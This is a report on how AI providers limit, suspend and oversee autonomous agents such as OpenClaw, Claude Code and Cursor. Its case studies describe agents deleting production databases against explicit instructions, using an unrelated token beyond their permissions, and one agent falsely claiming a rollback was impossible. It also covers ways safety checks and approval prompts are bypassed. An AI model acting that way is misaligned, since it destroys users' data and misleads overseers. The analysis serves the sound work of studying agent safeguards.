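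A default that asks less often can therefore protect people better if it keeps the sandbox. Under the app's Default preset, routine commands run without a prompt, but the agent still can't erase the rest of the disk. If Google had offered that preset on every operating system in February, some people who wanted Always Proceed might have been content with it, though those who wanted no interruptions at all would still have looked for an extension.

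Default settings matter most for people who never look for them, and Google is now seeking more users of this kind. On 9 November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes*, Antigravity gained a layout called Knowledge Work, for research, writing and everyday tasks. Copes reports that it hides the terminal and the record of code changes but runs the same agent. Its users will be more like Tassos than like the people on the developer forum. They are less likely to install an auto-accept extension or to recognise a dangerous command in a prompt. The sandbox protects them more than the prompt does, and Google could reasonably leave Turbo out of that layout.

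## The OpenClaw account suspensions and limits on usage

Google can cut off an Antigravity user's access to the model, though it can't prevent the user from installing an add-on that clicks the approval button. In February 2026, it cut off many customers who had connected their accounts to OpenClaw, an agent that can run day and night. Anthropic changed its terms the same month to keep OpenClaw off its subscriptions. Both companies stopped some unattended agents this way, but neither seems to have objected to OpenClaw itself, as long as customers paid by the amount used.

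### An agent that stays on

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created OpenClaw in November 2025. He first called it Clawdbot and changed the name after a trademark complaint from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend*. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that runs on the user's computer with whichever model the user connects. The user gives it instructions through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can send emails, manage a calendar, organise files, browse the web and write code.

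OpenClaw stays on in the background and can start tasks on a schedule, whereas a Claude Code session usually starts when somebody sits down to work. By May 2026, OpenClaw had about 3.2 million users.

OpenClaw's early security record was poor. Until a fix in January, any website the user visited could take control of the agent and run code on the user's machine. Researchers who audited its add-on marketplace found 824 malicious add-ons among 10,700. More than 30,000 copies of the program accepted connections from the internet without a login. Anyone who gave OpenClaw access to their mailbox and the only copies of their files, and then left it running, was reckless in the sense used here.

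### The suspensions in February

The dispute was about how OpenClaw's users paid. API customers pay for each token (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Subscribers pay a flat fee that covers the provider's own apps, and heavy users get far more tokens for it than the same money would buy through the API. Users who signed in to OpenClaw with a subscription got these cheaper tokens for an agent that might run all day.

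Anthropic acted first. Early in 2026, it changed a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and several similar tools suddenly stopped working with Claude subscriptions, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In mid-February, the company revised its terms to allow subscription logins only in Claude Code and on its own website.

Google went further and suspended accounts. In mid-February, customers who had used OpenClaw with an Antigravity login began getting an error message saying they had violated the terms of service. Some were paying $250 a month. Techzine's *Google intervenes in heavy use of Antigravity and Gemini* reports that customers said they had stayed within their paid quotas and received no clear warning.

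They also said the terms did not explicitly prohibit what they had done, which was probably wrong. *Important Reminder*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes section 6 of the Antigravity terms, which forbids "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us". But the phrase is in the middle of a rule against disrupting the service, where people paying for a product that Google advertises for its agents might not expect to find it.

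Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said that Google had cut off only Antigravity and that Gmail and other services still worked. PiunikaWeb (2026) found users who disputed this, including some who had also lost Gemini CLI and one who posted an email notice that Google had disabled their whole account, though the email did not mention OpenClaw. Google's support staff confirmed the loss of Gemini CLI access in a reply that a customer posted in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*. The customer learned after three weeks that the case fell under a "zero tolerance policy" and that Google could not reverse the suspension.

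Google reversed many other suspensions. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a Google employee announced a "system-wide automated unban" for everyone affected, and users confirmed their access had returned. At least one person reported a new suspension after the announcement, so Google had lifted earlier suspensions without changing the rule.

### What changed afterwards

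Anthropic did not suspend accounts on the scale that Google did. It emailed subscribers that from 4 April their subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw or other third-party agent programs. firloop reproduced the email in full in *Tell HN*. Subscribers could keep using OpenClaw with their Claude accounts if they turned on "extra usage", which Anthropic bills separately by the amount used. Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, and a refund to anyone who wanted to leave. For some people the new price was up to 50 times what they had been paying, according to The Next Web (2026), and Steinberger called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

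On 21 April, soon after the cut-off, Steinberger said that OpenClaw could use Claude subscriptions again. According to OpenClaw's documentation, quoted by Kocpc, Anthropic staff said this was allowed if OpenClaw worked through a copy of Claude Code on the same computer.

In June, Anthropic announced that agents would draw on a separate monthly credit instead of the subscription, then withdrew the plan about two hours later. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that third-party apps continued to draw on ordinary subscription limits. In October, Anthropic added monthly API credits to its more expensive plans. 新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026) points out that subscribers can spend these credits in any third-party tool that accepts a Claude API key. Some customers can therefore now run OpenClaw on credits that Anthropic gives them.

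The rule is still rather unclear. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* reserves subscription logins for "ordinary use" of Anthropic's own applications. It bars outside developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions, and allows Anthropic to enforce this without notice. But it also lets subscribers sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, which OpenClaw's main method relies on. OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* describes another method, in which OpenClaw saves a login token and includes a Claude Code version number in its requests. This method seems harder to reconcile with the rule. Someone running OpenClaw on a Claude subscription today probably won't be suspended suddenly, but has no guarantee.

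OpenAI took the opposite position. It had hired Steinberger in February, and on 2 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could sign in to OpenClaw with a ChatGPT account and use their subscription there. A $20 ChatGPT Plus subscription was enough. Altman set no conditions about supervising or isolating the agent.

### The companies' reasons

Mohan wrote that Google had seen "a massive increase in malicious usage of the Antigravity backend", in a post that VentureBeat quotes in full. Mohan applied the word "malicious", which suggests an attack, to using the product in an unintended way. Mohan said this had "tremendously degraded the quality of service" for others, and that Google had limited capacity and wanted to be fair to its "actual users". VentureBeat noted that Google did not present the suspensions as a security measure.

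Anthropic gave similar reasons. In its email, it cited the "outsized strain" that these tools put on its systems. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Neither explanation mentions deleted files, leaked passwords or the lack of supervision. In the same email, Anthropic offered discounts of up to 30% to customers who bought extra usage in advance, which suggests that it did not want fewer unattended agents.

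Some users suspected a commercial motive. In firloop's thread, the commenter goosejuice argued that five-hour and weekly limits already protected Anthropic's capacity, and that anyone could run Claude Code around the clock using its built-in scheduling. On this view, Anthropic was subsidising its own tools to keep people on its platform. jmalicki replied that a flat fee only works because most subscribers are asleep or busy for much of the week, whereas an OpenClaw user might consume six to eight times as much as a person would. Both could be right. Load explains why Anthropic wanted to act, and commercial interest may explain why it restricted outside programs instead of lowering everyone's limits. Google had a competitive motive too, since it acted about a week after Steinberger joined OpenAI.

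The companies' treatment of API customers supports the idea that safety was not their main concern. Anthropic let people use OpenClaw with a paid API key throughout. Google's support staff objected specifically to using Antigravity's servers for another product. In *[Urgent] Mass 403 ToS Bans on Gemini API/Antigravity*, a customer who supported the suspensions reported using an API key with their own tools without trouble. A suspended user could therefore pay more to connect the same agent to the same mailbox with the same settings.

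Neither Google nor Anthropic made a safety argument for restricting OpenClaw, though they could have made a reasonable one. OpenClaw's worst flaws were public by early February, and an outside program doesn't necessarily keep the provider's own checks. According to OpenClaw, it controls the approvals when it runs Claude Code through a subscriber's login, so Anthropic's work on better permission defaults may not help these users. A provider worried about carelessness might reasonably have reserved cheap access for programs with a sandbox or a reviewer model. OpenAI allowed OpenClaw access.

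### Limits on subscriptions and API accounts

Most OpenClaw users can now access a frontier model, so the control they are most likely to encounter is a usage limit. Claude and ChatGPT subscriptions have used both five-hour and weekly limits. When a customer reaches either one, the agent stops until the limit resets, unless the customer pays for more.

Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* gives the usage limits for Claude's plans as multiples of what a Pro subscriber gets. In late October 2026, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified subscribers to its $200 plan, now called Ultra, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported. Verification is meant to prevent fraud and abuse.

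OpenAI has also changed its limits according to how much computing power it can spare. It dropped the five-hour limit after releasing GPT-5.6 in July, then restored it for Plus subscribers on 25 August. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's stated purpose was to manage computing resources, and that the limit did not apply to the more expensive Pro plans.

*How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026), by the consultancy FinOps LLM, studied 27 weekly periods and estimated what these allowances would have cost at API prices. The median for a full week on Plus was $67. The figures for Pro are projections that assume OpenAI scales the weekly allowance as advertised.

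| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Max | $100 | 5 times Pro | 5 times Pro |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | None for verified accounts | 10 times Pro |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | Yes | Worth about $67 at API prices |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | None as of August | Worth about $335 |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | None as of August | Worth about $1,340 |

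The ChatGPT figures date from September and may already be out of date. OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits* announced that ChatGPT and Codex would share one allowance, measured in tokens, from December. OpenAI expects that most users won't have to wait for a reset more often than before, but *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) notes that OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the new allowance. Google also sells Antigravity with quotas, but the suspended users' complaint shows that staying within a quota did not protect them from enforcement.

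API customers face different limits. A rate limit caps the requests or tokens an account can send per minute, and providers usually raise it as the customer spends more. It slows down a busy agent, while a spending cap ends the agent's run because the provider stops answering requests once the money runs out. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, requests stop when the monthly credits run out, unless the customer has bought more or turned on automatic top-up.

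### The cost of running day and night

Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on Claude Opus 5.5, and it sends one request a minute around the clock. Every request has to include the conversation so far, which averages 100,000 tokens. Anthropic charges much less for text that its servers have recently processed and stored in a cache. Each request also adds 2,000 tokens of new material, such as the text of an email, and the model writes 500 tokens in reply. At the prices in OpenClaw's documentation, one request costs:

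- 100,000 tokens from the cache at $0.20 per million: 2 cents
- 2,000 new tokens at $5 per million: 1 cent
- 500 tokens of output at $20 per million: 1 cent

Each request costs 4 cents, so 1,440 requests a day cost $57.60, or about $1,730 over a 30-day month. The same requests would cost about $43 a day with Sonnet 5.5.

These assumptions are rough, but the result is close to what one user paid. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw* reports that its analyst paid $25 to $50 a day for OpenClaw after losing subscription access. Some published estimates are far higher. New Claw Times' *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Subscriptions to 3.2 Million OpenClaw Users for $23/Month* repeats a marketer's claim that one agent could cost $1,000 to $5,000 a day. Caching may explain part of the gap, since the agent in this example would cost about $600 a day without it.

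The next table shows which limit this agent would reach first. For ChatGPT, it assumes that an agent on an OpenAI model would also use $57.60 a day at OpenAI's API prices.

| How the customer pays | Cost per month | What stops the agent first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | The weekly limit after about 28 hours of running, or the five-hour limit if that is tighter |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | The weekly limit, late on the sixth day |
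| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | Nothing; the agent uses about 30% of the weekly allowance |
| API credits included with Claude Max | $100 | The credits run out after about 42 hours |
| API credits included with Claude Ultra | $200 | The credits run out after about 83 hours |
| API with automatic top-up | About $1,730 | Probably nothing until the customer sees the bill |

Claude's subscription limits are harder to convert into hours. In firloop's thread in April, one user reported that filling a five-hour window used about 10% of the weekly allowance, and another had just seen it use 20%. If those figures are right, an agent that filled every window would use up its weekly allowance in one to two days. The five-hour limit would interrupt it along the way, and then the weekly limit would stop it. A verified Ultra subscriber would hit only the weekly limit.

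Many subscribers can also pay to continue after they reach a limit. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* lists credits as one option. If subscribers turn these on before going to bed, an agent left running overnight can continue past the limit, and they pay for the extra usage.

### Whether price and caps restrain careless use

The best argument for limits is that they reduce how much agents run unattended, even though the companies introduced them for other reasons. Under a flat fee, leaving an agent on overnight costs nothing extra, so a user has little reason to turn it off. At $57.60 a day, the user has to consider whether the work is worth doing. The Forrester analyst found even $25 to $50 a day unacceptable and had to rethink the whole setup. Caps also protect people who forget that an agent is running, because an agent stuck in a loop on a Plus subscription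 will stop within a day or two.

But in the example above, a request that ends with the agent deleting a folder costs about 4 cents, the same as one that files an email. Any usage limit low enough to prevent the deletion would also keep the agent from being useful.

A rough calculation shows how much a usage cap can help. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 leads to serious, irreversible damage. An agent that runs all week sends 10,080 requests and has about a 64% chance of causing such damage. On ChatGPT Plus, the weekly limit, which was never meant to improve safety, stops the agent after about 1,675 requests and cuts the chance to about 15%. But the allowance renews each week, so the chance rises to about 81% over ten weeks.

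With no usage limit, a reviewer model that blocks nine in ten damaging commands would cut the agent's chance of causing damage in a full week to about 10%. Anthropic's reviewer blocked roughly that share of the commands planted in its study. On these assumptions, an agent that runs all week with a good reviewer is safer than one with no reviewer that the limit stops after 28 hours, and it finishes six times as much work.

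Limits can make some use less safe. A customer who pays by the token may switch to a cheaper model that makes more mistakes. A limit can also stop an agent halfway through a job, for instance after it has deleted the old copy of a database but before it has finished restoring the new one. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting Claude Code work briefly past the five-hour limit to finish its current step. But a job can take many steps, so the agent may still stop partway through, and someone who left it alone overnight may not find the half-finished work until morning.

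Limits also burden heavy users most, even careful ones, though those who want to run agents longest can pay to avoid them. Anthropic advertises Ultra for "your longest tasks", and the agent in the example could run without a break on ChatGPT Pro 20x for $200 a month.

Access restrictions have similar weaknesses. Google's suspensions stopped unattended agents more abruptly than any usage limit, but they affected careful and careless users alike. People who lost access could pay for an API key, move to OpenAI or, as some considered doing, run a model on their own hardware. Google's explanation gave them no reason to supervise the agent better after switching.

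To address carelessness, a provider could base its limits on the time since a person last took part. For example, it might pause an agent after twelve hours without a message from its user and ask whether to continue. This would catch forgotten agents without penalising someone who works with an agent intensively all day. It would also interrupt safe overnight jobs, so users would need a way to extend the time. The limit would be easy to get around, because OpenClaw can send scheduled messages, and a provider's server may have no reliable way to tell those from messages a person typed.

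## Agents that other companies build on a provider's API

People who connect OpenClaw to an API key choose their own agent program. Many others use an agent without dealing with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because another company has bought access to a model and built a product around it. Examples include Replit, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, and the code editor Cursor. Such products don't come with the permission prompts in Claude Code and Codex, so the developer has to build its own or do without. A Replit agent deleted a live database in July 2025, and a Cursor agent did the same in April 2026, both while running Claude models.

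### Who decides whether a tool runs

Through an API, a model proposes actions just as it does in Claude Code, but the developer writes the program that carries them out. The developer also gives the model its list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. An online shop might define a tool called `refund_order`, which takes an order number and an amount. When the model selects it, the provider's reply contains the name and the filled-in arguments, and the shop's own code pays the refund. The program that does this can be very short:

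```
send the request
while the reply asks for a tool:
    run the tool
    send back the result
```

This loop has no built-in approval step. If the shop wants an employee to confirm large refunds, its developer has to add that step before "run the tool". *Tool Use Concepts*, a developer guide to Claude's API, warns that a ready-made version of the loop runs tools automatically, and suggests that developers "consider requiring confirmation for destructive operations". OpenAI similarly makes the developer's application responsible for permissions when an agent operates a browser or desktop, and advises asking for approval before the agent makes changes, though developers can ignore either suggestion.

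The provider also knows less about what each action does. According to Anthropic, the vast majority of tool use on its API involves tools that developers define themselves. Claude receives a tool's description and results, but never the code behind it. A tool described as tidying up old records might archive them or delete them permanently.

### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app by instructing Replit's agent. On 18 July, he said that the agent had deleted the app's production database.

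Replit had moved its agent to Claude Sonnet 4 in May (Replit, 2025). The Stack reports that Lemkin used both Sonnet 4 and the more expensive Opus 4. He was apparently using Sonnet 4 when the deletion happened, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent did not have to find a password.

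Lemkin had also told the agent to stop making changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Standing instructions in the file `replit.md` required the agent to change nothing without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. When some database queries came back empty, the agent still ran `npm run db:push`, which developers normally use to make a database's structure match their code.

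The deletion removed records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. According to heise online, he described the app as a demo that contained real data and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of working time. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described the rollback feature, and doubted whether "production" was the right word for a hastily built pet project.

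The agent's widely repeated explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence about the cause. A model's account of its earlier actions is just more generated text, and this agent had also been wrong about the backup.

NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days, Replit began separating development databases from production ones. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything, and gave the agent access to the documentation on rollbacks.

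According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read live data through a read-only copy but cannot change it. Changes to the live database's structure take effect only when the user publishes the app and approves them. This control is enforced, since no setting lets a careless user give the agent write access. It probably doesn't cover a database the user has connected from another company. Some older apps may also have stayed unprotected for longer than Replit first suggested. In July 2025 Replit expected the protection to reach all users within weeks, but its documentation still explains how to check whether an older app uses a single database for development and production.

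### PocketOS and the token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it found that some credentials didn't match.
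2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It looked for a token that would let it use Railway's API, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to manage domain names.
4. It used the token in a single web request to delete the volume, which took nine seconds.

Crane had not known that the token could do this, and wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token to particular operations or environments. Railway disputes part of that. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. The easiest route produced a token with access to the whole account.

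Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. According to Crane, the agent's instructions from Cursor and PocketOS included rules against guessing and running destructive commands unless asked. The second rule, as the agent quoted it, was about Git commands, so its purpose extended to a web request to a hosting company but its wording did not. Crane does not mention any approval prompt in Cursor, which was presumably set to run commands without one.

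Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, and the backups seemed to be gone too. PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies no longer had any record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all of the data.

Railway also changed its API so that users can undo a deletion within 48 hours, as they already could on its website. It applied the same 48-hour delay to deleting backups. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a Railway service that issues short-lived tokens for projects the user selects. An agent can still misuse a tool it has permission to use, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent cannot "go rogue" there is too confident. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions any change by Cursor.

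Crane is partly to blame for the PocketOS deletion. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises him for storing the token where the agent could find it. But he had given the agent rules and a test environment, so he had taken more care than someone who turns off every check.

### What Anthropic could have seen and done

In both cases, Anthropic's models proposed the command before anything was lost, so the server could have withheld it. The table shows the information available to the server.

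| | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed command | A routine one, `npm run db:push` | A web request containing the word `volumeDelete` |
| Warning signs in the conversation | The user had forbidden changes | The user hadn't asked for a deletion, and the token came from an unrelated file |
| What the conversation probably lacked | That the database was live | That the token and the volume affected production |

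A filter that checked only commands might have caught the second action but would have had no basis for blocking the first. A reviewer model that also read the conversation could have flagged both, because neither action matched what the user had asked for. It would not have needed information about whether either database was live.

In March 2026, Anthropic launched such a reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode. It would probably have blocked the PocketOS deletion the following month, but it was part of Claude Code, and PocketOS was using Cursor. The Replit accident happened eight months before the launch.

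Anthropic could also have acted against the products afterwards, but the accounts by SaaStr, heise online, Crane and Abdelwahab mention no such action. Anthropic kept supplying both companies. Replit (2026) moved its agent's Power mode to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In August, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to The State of AI.

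A warning, or a requirement to add a check before destructive commands, would have made more sense than cutting off either company. The accounts with Anthropic presumably belonged to Replit and Cursor, so suspending one would have taken Claude away from all of that company's customers because of one accident. It also wouldn't have fixed the shared database or the overly powerful token. Anthropic may have privately issued a warning or asked for such a check, but there is no public sign of it.

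Providers can withdraw a model from an entire product. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company, OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice that it would do so. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, and did not mention careless agents. It also said its agreement with Cursor let it leave only because the ownership had changed, and only within a narrow window. If other large customers have similar agreements, a provider may find it hard to drop a product that is careless but has not clearly broken the rules.

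### Whether responsibility belongs to the developer

The providers' terms mostly make the customer, here the developer, responsible for an agent. This makes good practical sense because the developer chooses the tools, issues the credentials and can find out which data is live. Only Replit, for example, could separate the databases. That change was more reliable than any check on the text of a command, and it works whichever model Replit uses. If a provider took responsibility for these details, developers would have less reason to get them right.

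But the argument assumes that the developer understands the setting, and in both incidents someone close to the data did not. Lemkin thought he had a separate test database, and Crane thought his token could only manage domain names. The relevant knowledge was split between companies. Replit knew how its databases worked and Railway knew what its tokens could do, but Cursor had written general safety instructions without knowing about PocketOS's token.

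The opposing argument is that a provider serving thousands of products is the only party that can set minimum safeguards for all of them. Otherwise, each developer may learn from its own accident. Replit's new database arrangement did not protect PocketOS nine months later, but a check on Anthropic's server could have covered both. The car rental companies had even less influence, because they had no say in which agent PocketOS used or how.

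Companies that store data can also set minimum safeguards, so less depends on the AI provider. Crane argues that enforcement has to happen at those companies, because instructions to a model are only advice. Railway's 48-hour delay now protects its customers from mistakes by people and by any model, including open-weight ones, but it covers only data held by Railway.

A provider's minimum would also have drawbacks. Suppose Anthropic made its reviewer compulsory and the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, as it did in Anthropic's tests in March. In a product that made 100,000 tool calls a day, it would wrongly stop 400 of them, often with nobody available to approve them. The error rate might be higher in other companies' products, because the tests covered coding by Anthropic's own staff and the reviewer would know less about what an unfamiliar tool does.

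These drawbacks are a reason to keep the minimum narrow. A server could check only calls that look irreversible and that the conversation doesn't authorise, leaving the developer to decide what the agent can access. This rule would still have applied to the PocketOS deletion, where the command was obviously destructive, but it might have missed the Replit deletion, where the command looked routine.

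### The minimums that providers already set

Google comes closest to such a minimum, but only for agents that operate a screen through its Computer Use tool. Google's *Computer Use* explains that a safety system can classify a proposed click or keystroke as allowed, blocked or needing the user's confirmation. The system looks for actions including payments, messages, and file changes or deletions, so it targets ordinary mistakes as well as abuse.

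Developers can turn off some of the categories with a line of code. In Google's example, the developer turns off the check on data changes for an agent that is about to "clean up the local folder", the kind of task in which the earlier user could have lost the photographs in `site-old`. Google cautions that the system may still ask for confirmation.

Even then, the developer's code has to ask a person to confirm, and Google's server receives only a statement that somebody agreed. Google's sample function is a placeholder that prints the warning and continues without waiting for an answer. A developer could easily leave it in. That would probably break Google's rule against automatically bypassing confirmation requests, but Google might be unable to tell.

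OpenAI has a similar mechanism for its computer-use tool. When a reply includes a safety check, the developer's code has to acknowledge it in the next request. In the forum thread *Computer tool has unacknowledged safety check*, a developer whose agent was operating Windows kept getting an error because the code didn't do this, and asked how to make the agent ignore it and continue. One of the checks was for malicious instructions, which protects more against attackers than against carelessness.

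A developer's code can acknowledge the safety checks without asking a person. The starter code in Steel's *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* acknowledges every check automatically by default, though Steel tells developers to change this before using it in production. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends a different method, in which the model writes a script and the developer's code runs it. OpenAI's sample code for this method has no step for acknowledging safety checks and leaves the permission rules to a function that the developer has to write.

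Anthropic's minimum safeguards are in its Agent SDK, which has a strict default for runs that nobody is watching. The SDK also prevents developers from putting a sub-agent in bypass mode when the main agent is in a stricter mode. But they can put the main agent in bypass mode. Anthropic warns that a developer who approves only file reading may expect a read-only agent, but in bypass mode the agent can still edit files and run shell commands. Developers who write their own agent loop don't get any of the SDK's checks.

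None of these minimums clearly covers what happened at Replit or PocketOS. Both agents deleted data with typed commands. Google's and OpenAI's screen-control checks don't address such commands, and Anthropic's protection against deleting important folders applies only to commands such as `rm`.

Anthropic could offer its reviewer through the API and turn it on by default for tools that run commands or change data. Developers whose agents work in disposable environments could turn it off. Others would turn it off for convenience, and Steel's example suggests that some might do so without deciding to, by copying someone else's starter code that already has it off.

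## Bans, identity checks and withheld models

Anthropic kept supplying Replit and Cursor after their agents deleted customers' databases, though it does cut off other customers in very large numbers. Providers can also refuse to sell a model to some customers or to anyone, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. Users cannot switch these controls off in a settings file, but the companies designed most of them to stop people who intend harm. Only OpenAI's decision to cancel a model called GPT-6.1 Astra clearly addressed a danger that careless users face.

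### Millions of bans

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic had reported 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million for the second half. The half-yearly total roughly doubled and then rose almost eightfold.

These totals are not broken down by reason. Anthropic's help page on appeals lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, violations of the terms of service, and opening an account from an unsupported location. At 63,000 bans a day, software presumably makes most of the decisions. The number of people banned may be far smaller than the totals, because someone who opens hundreds of accounts to evade a ban would be counted hundreds of times.

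Hacking may account for very few of Anthropic's bans. The company banned more than two million accounts in 2025. Its study of attackers' behaviour covered 832 accounts banned for breaking its cyber rules between March 2025 and March 2026. If those were most of the cyber bans in that period, hacking accounted for well under one in a thousand bans, but the study may have covered only a selection.

Banned customers filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, compared with about 3% (1,700 of 52,000) in the previous half-year. The comparison is loose, because some appeals will concern bans from an earlier period. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. Either way, it decided that it had wrongly banned tens of thousands of customers. A rule against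 carelessness would be harder to apply than a rule against fraud, and would probably produce more mistakes.

OpenAI and Google publish less about how many accounts they ban. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports and several hundred government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but no total for bans. OpenAI (2025) counted more than 40 networks it had disrupted and reported since February 2024, but a network can have any number of accounts. Google wrote that it disables malicious accounts on Gemini, but not how many. Without comparable totals, there is no good way to tell which company is strictest.

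### How providers find violations

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says that automated systems, from simple blocklists to reasoning models, search for content that may break the rules, and that staff may review what they flag. OpenAI also acts on reports from users and outsiders. Its sanctions include warnings, limits on access and termination. It considers how severe the violation was and whether the customer had broken the rules before.

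Anthropic similarly combines proactive detection with reports from users, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Tips from other companies can also prompt investigations. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment and romance scams after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

These methods work poorly against carelessness because careless users show no sign of bad intent for a classifier to detect. People are also unlikely to report their own careless use to the provider when its model deletes their photographs.

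A provider is more likely to notice a careless customer if the customer's agent reaches someone else's systems. A classifier could mistake the agent for an attacker if it floods a stranger's server with requests or tries passwords it happened to find, and the victim might complain. The provider might then ban the customer without establishing that the cause was neglect. The ban would remove a dangerous agent but would not tell other customers which precautions to take.

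### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign run largely by Claude Code agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and breached a handful.

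Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign, such as approving the move from one stage to the next. In one example from the full report, Anthropic estimated that the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second.

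Anthropic gave no start date, so the length of the whole campaign is unclear, but some of the agents' work continued across several days. The attackers hid the purpose of the work from Claude, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it expanded its detection systems, improved its classifiers for cyber activity and began work on spotting autonomous attacks earlier.

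Anthropic banned these customers for spying. Running agents with a high degree of autonomy was not itself an offence. In one respect, the attackers supervised their agents better than some ordinary customers do, because they reviewed the agents' findings and approved the main steps. A developer who leaves an agent in bypass mode overnight doesn't approve any of its actions. The attackers also had reason to check Claude's work, since its reports sometimes included overstated findings or made-up credentials that didn't work.

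None of Anthropic's listed changes limited how long or how independently Claude Code can work. Over the following year, the company made Claude Code more autonomous by default. The two decisions are compatible if the aim is to stop spies, since honest customers also find long unattended runs useful.

A ban suits this kind of case because the attackers needed access for days, so cutting them off at any point reduced the harm. A ban would come too late to stop a careless deletion like the one at PocketOS, where the Cursor agent took nine seconds to delete the company's data.

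Anthropic's later cases also involve people who meant harm. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall under cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (illicitly using Claude's output to train another model). Careless users appear as potential victims, since the report lists OpenClaw installations among opportunistic criminals' targets. However, Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the selection can't show that it never acts over carelessness.

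The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came from OpenAI's internal tests with reduced safeguards, so it is not an example of careless use by a customer.

### Identity checks for cyber work

A provider can withhold risky abilities until it has checked who is asking, rather than waiting to ban someone. OpenAI does this for cybersecurity, where the same skill can help a company find a flaw in its own systems or help a criminal exploit it. *Request Daybreak Access* describes the Daybreak programme, which gives vetted customers OpenAI's most capable models for such work. The table follows the tiers in the programme's troubleshooting guide.

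| Access | Who can have it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary customers | Nothing; the usual cyber safeguards apply |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals from Astra as well, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | Use of GPT-6 Cyber |

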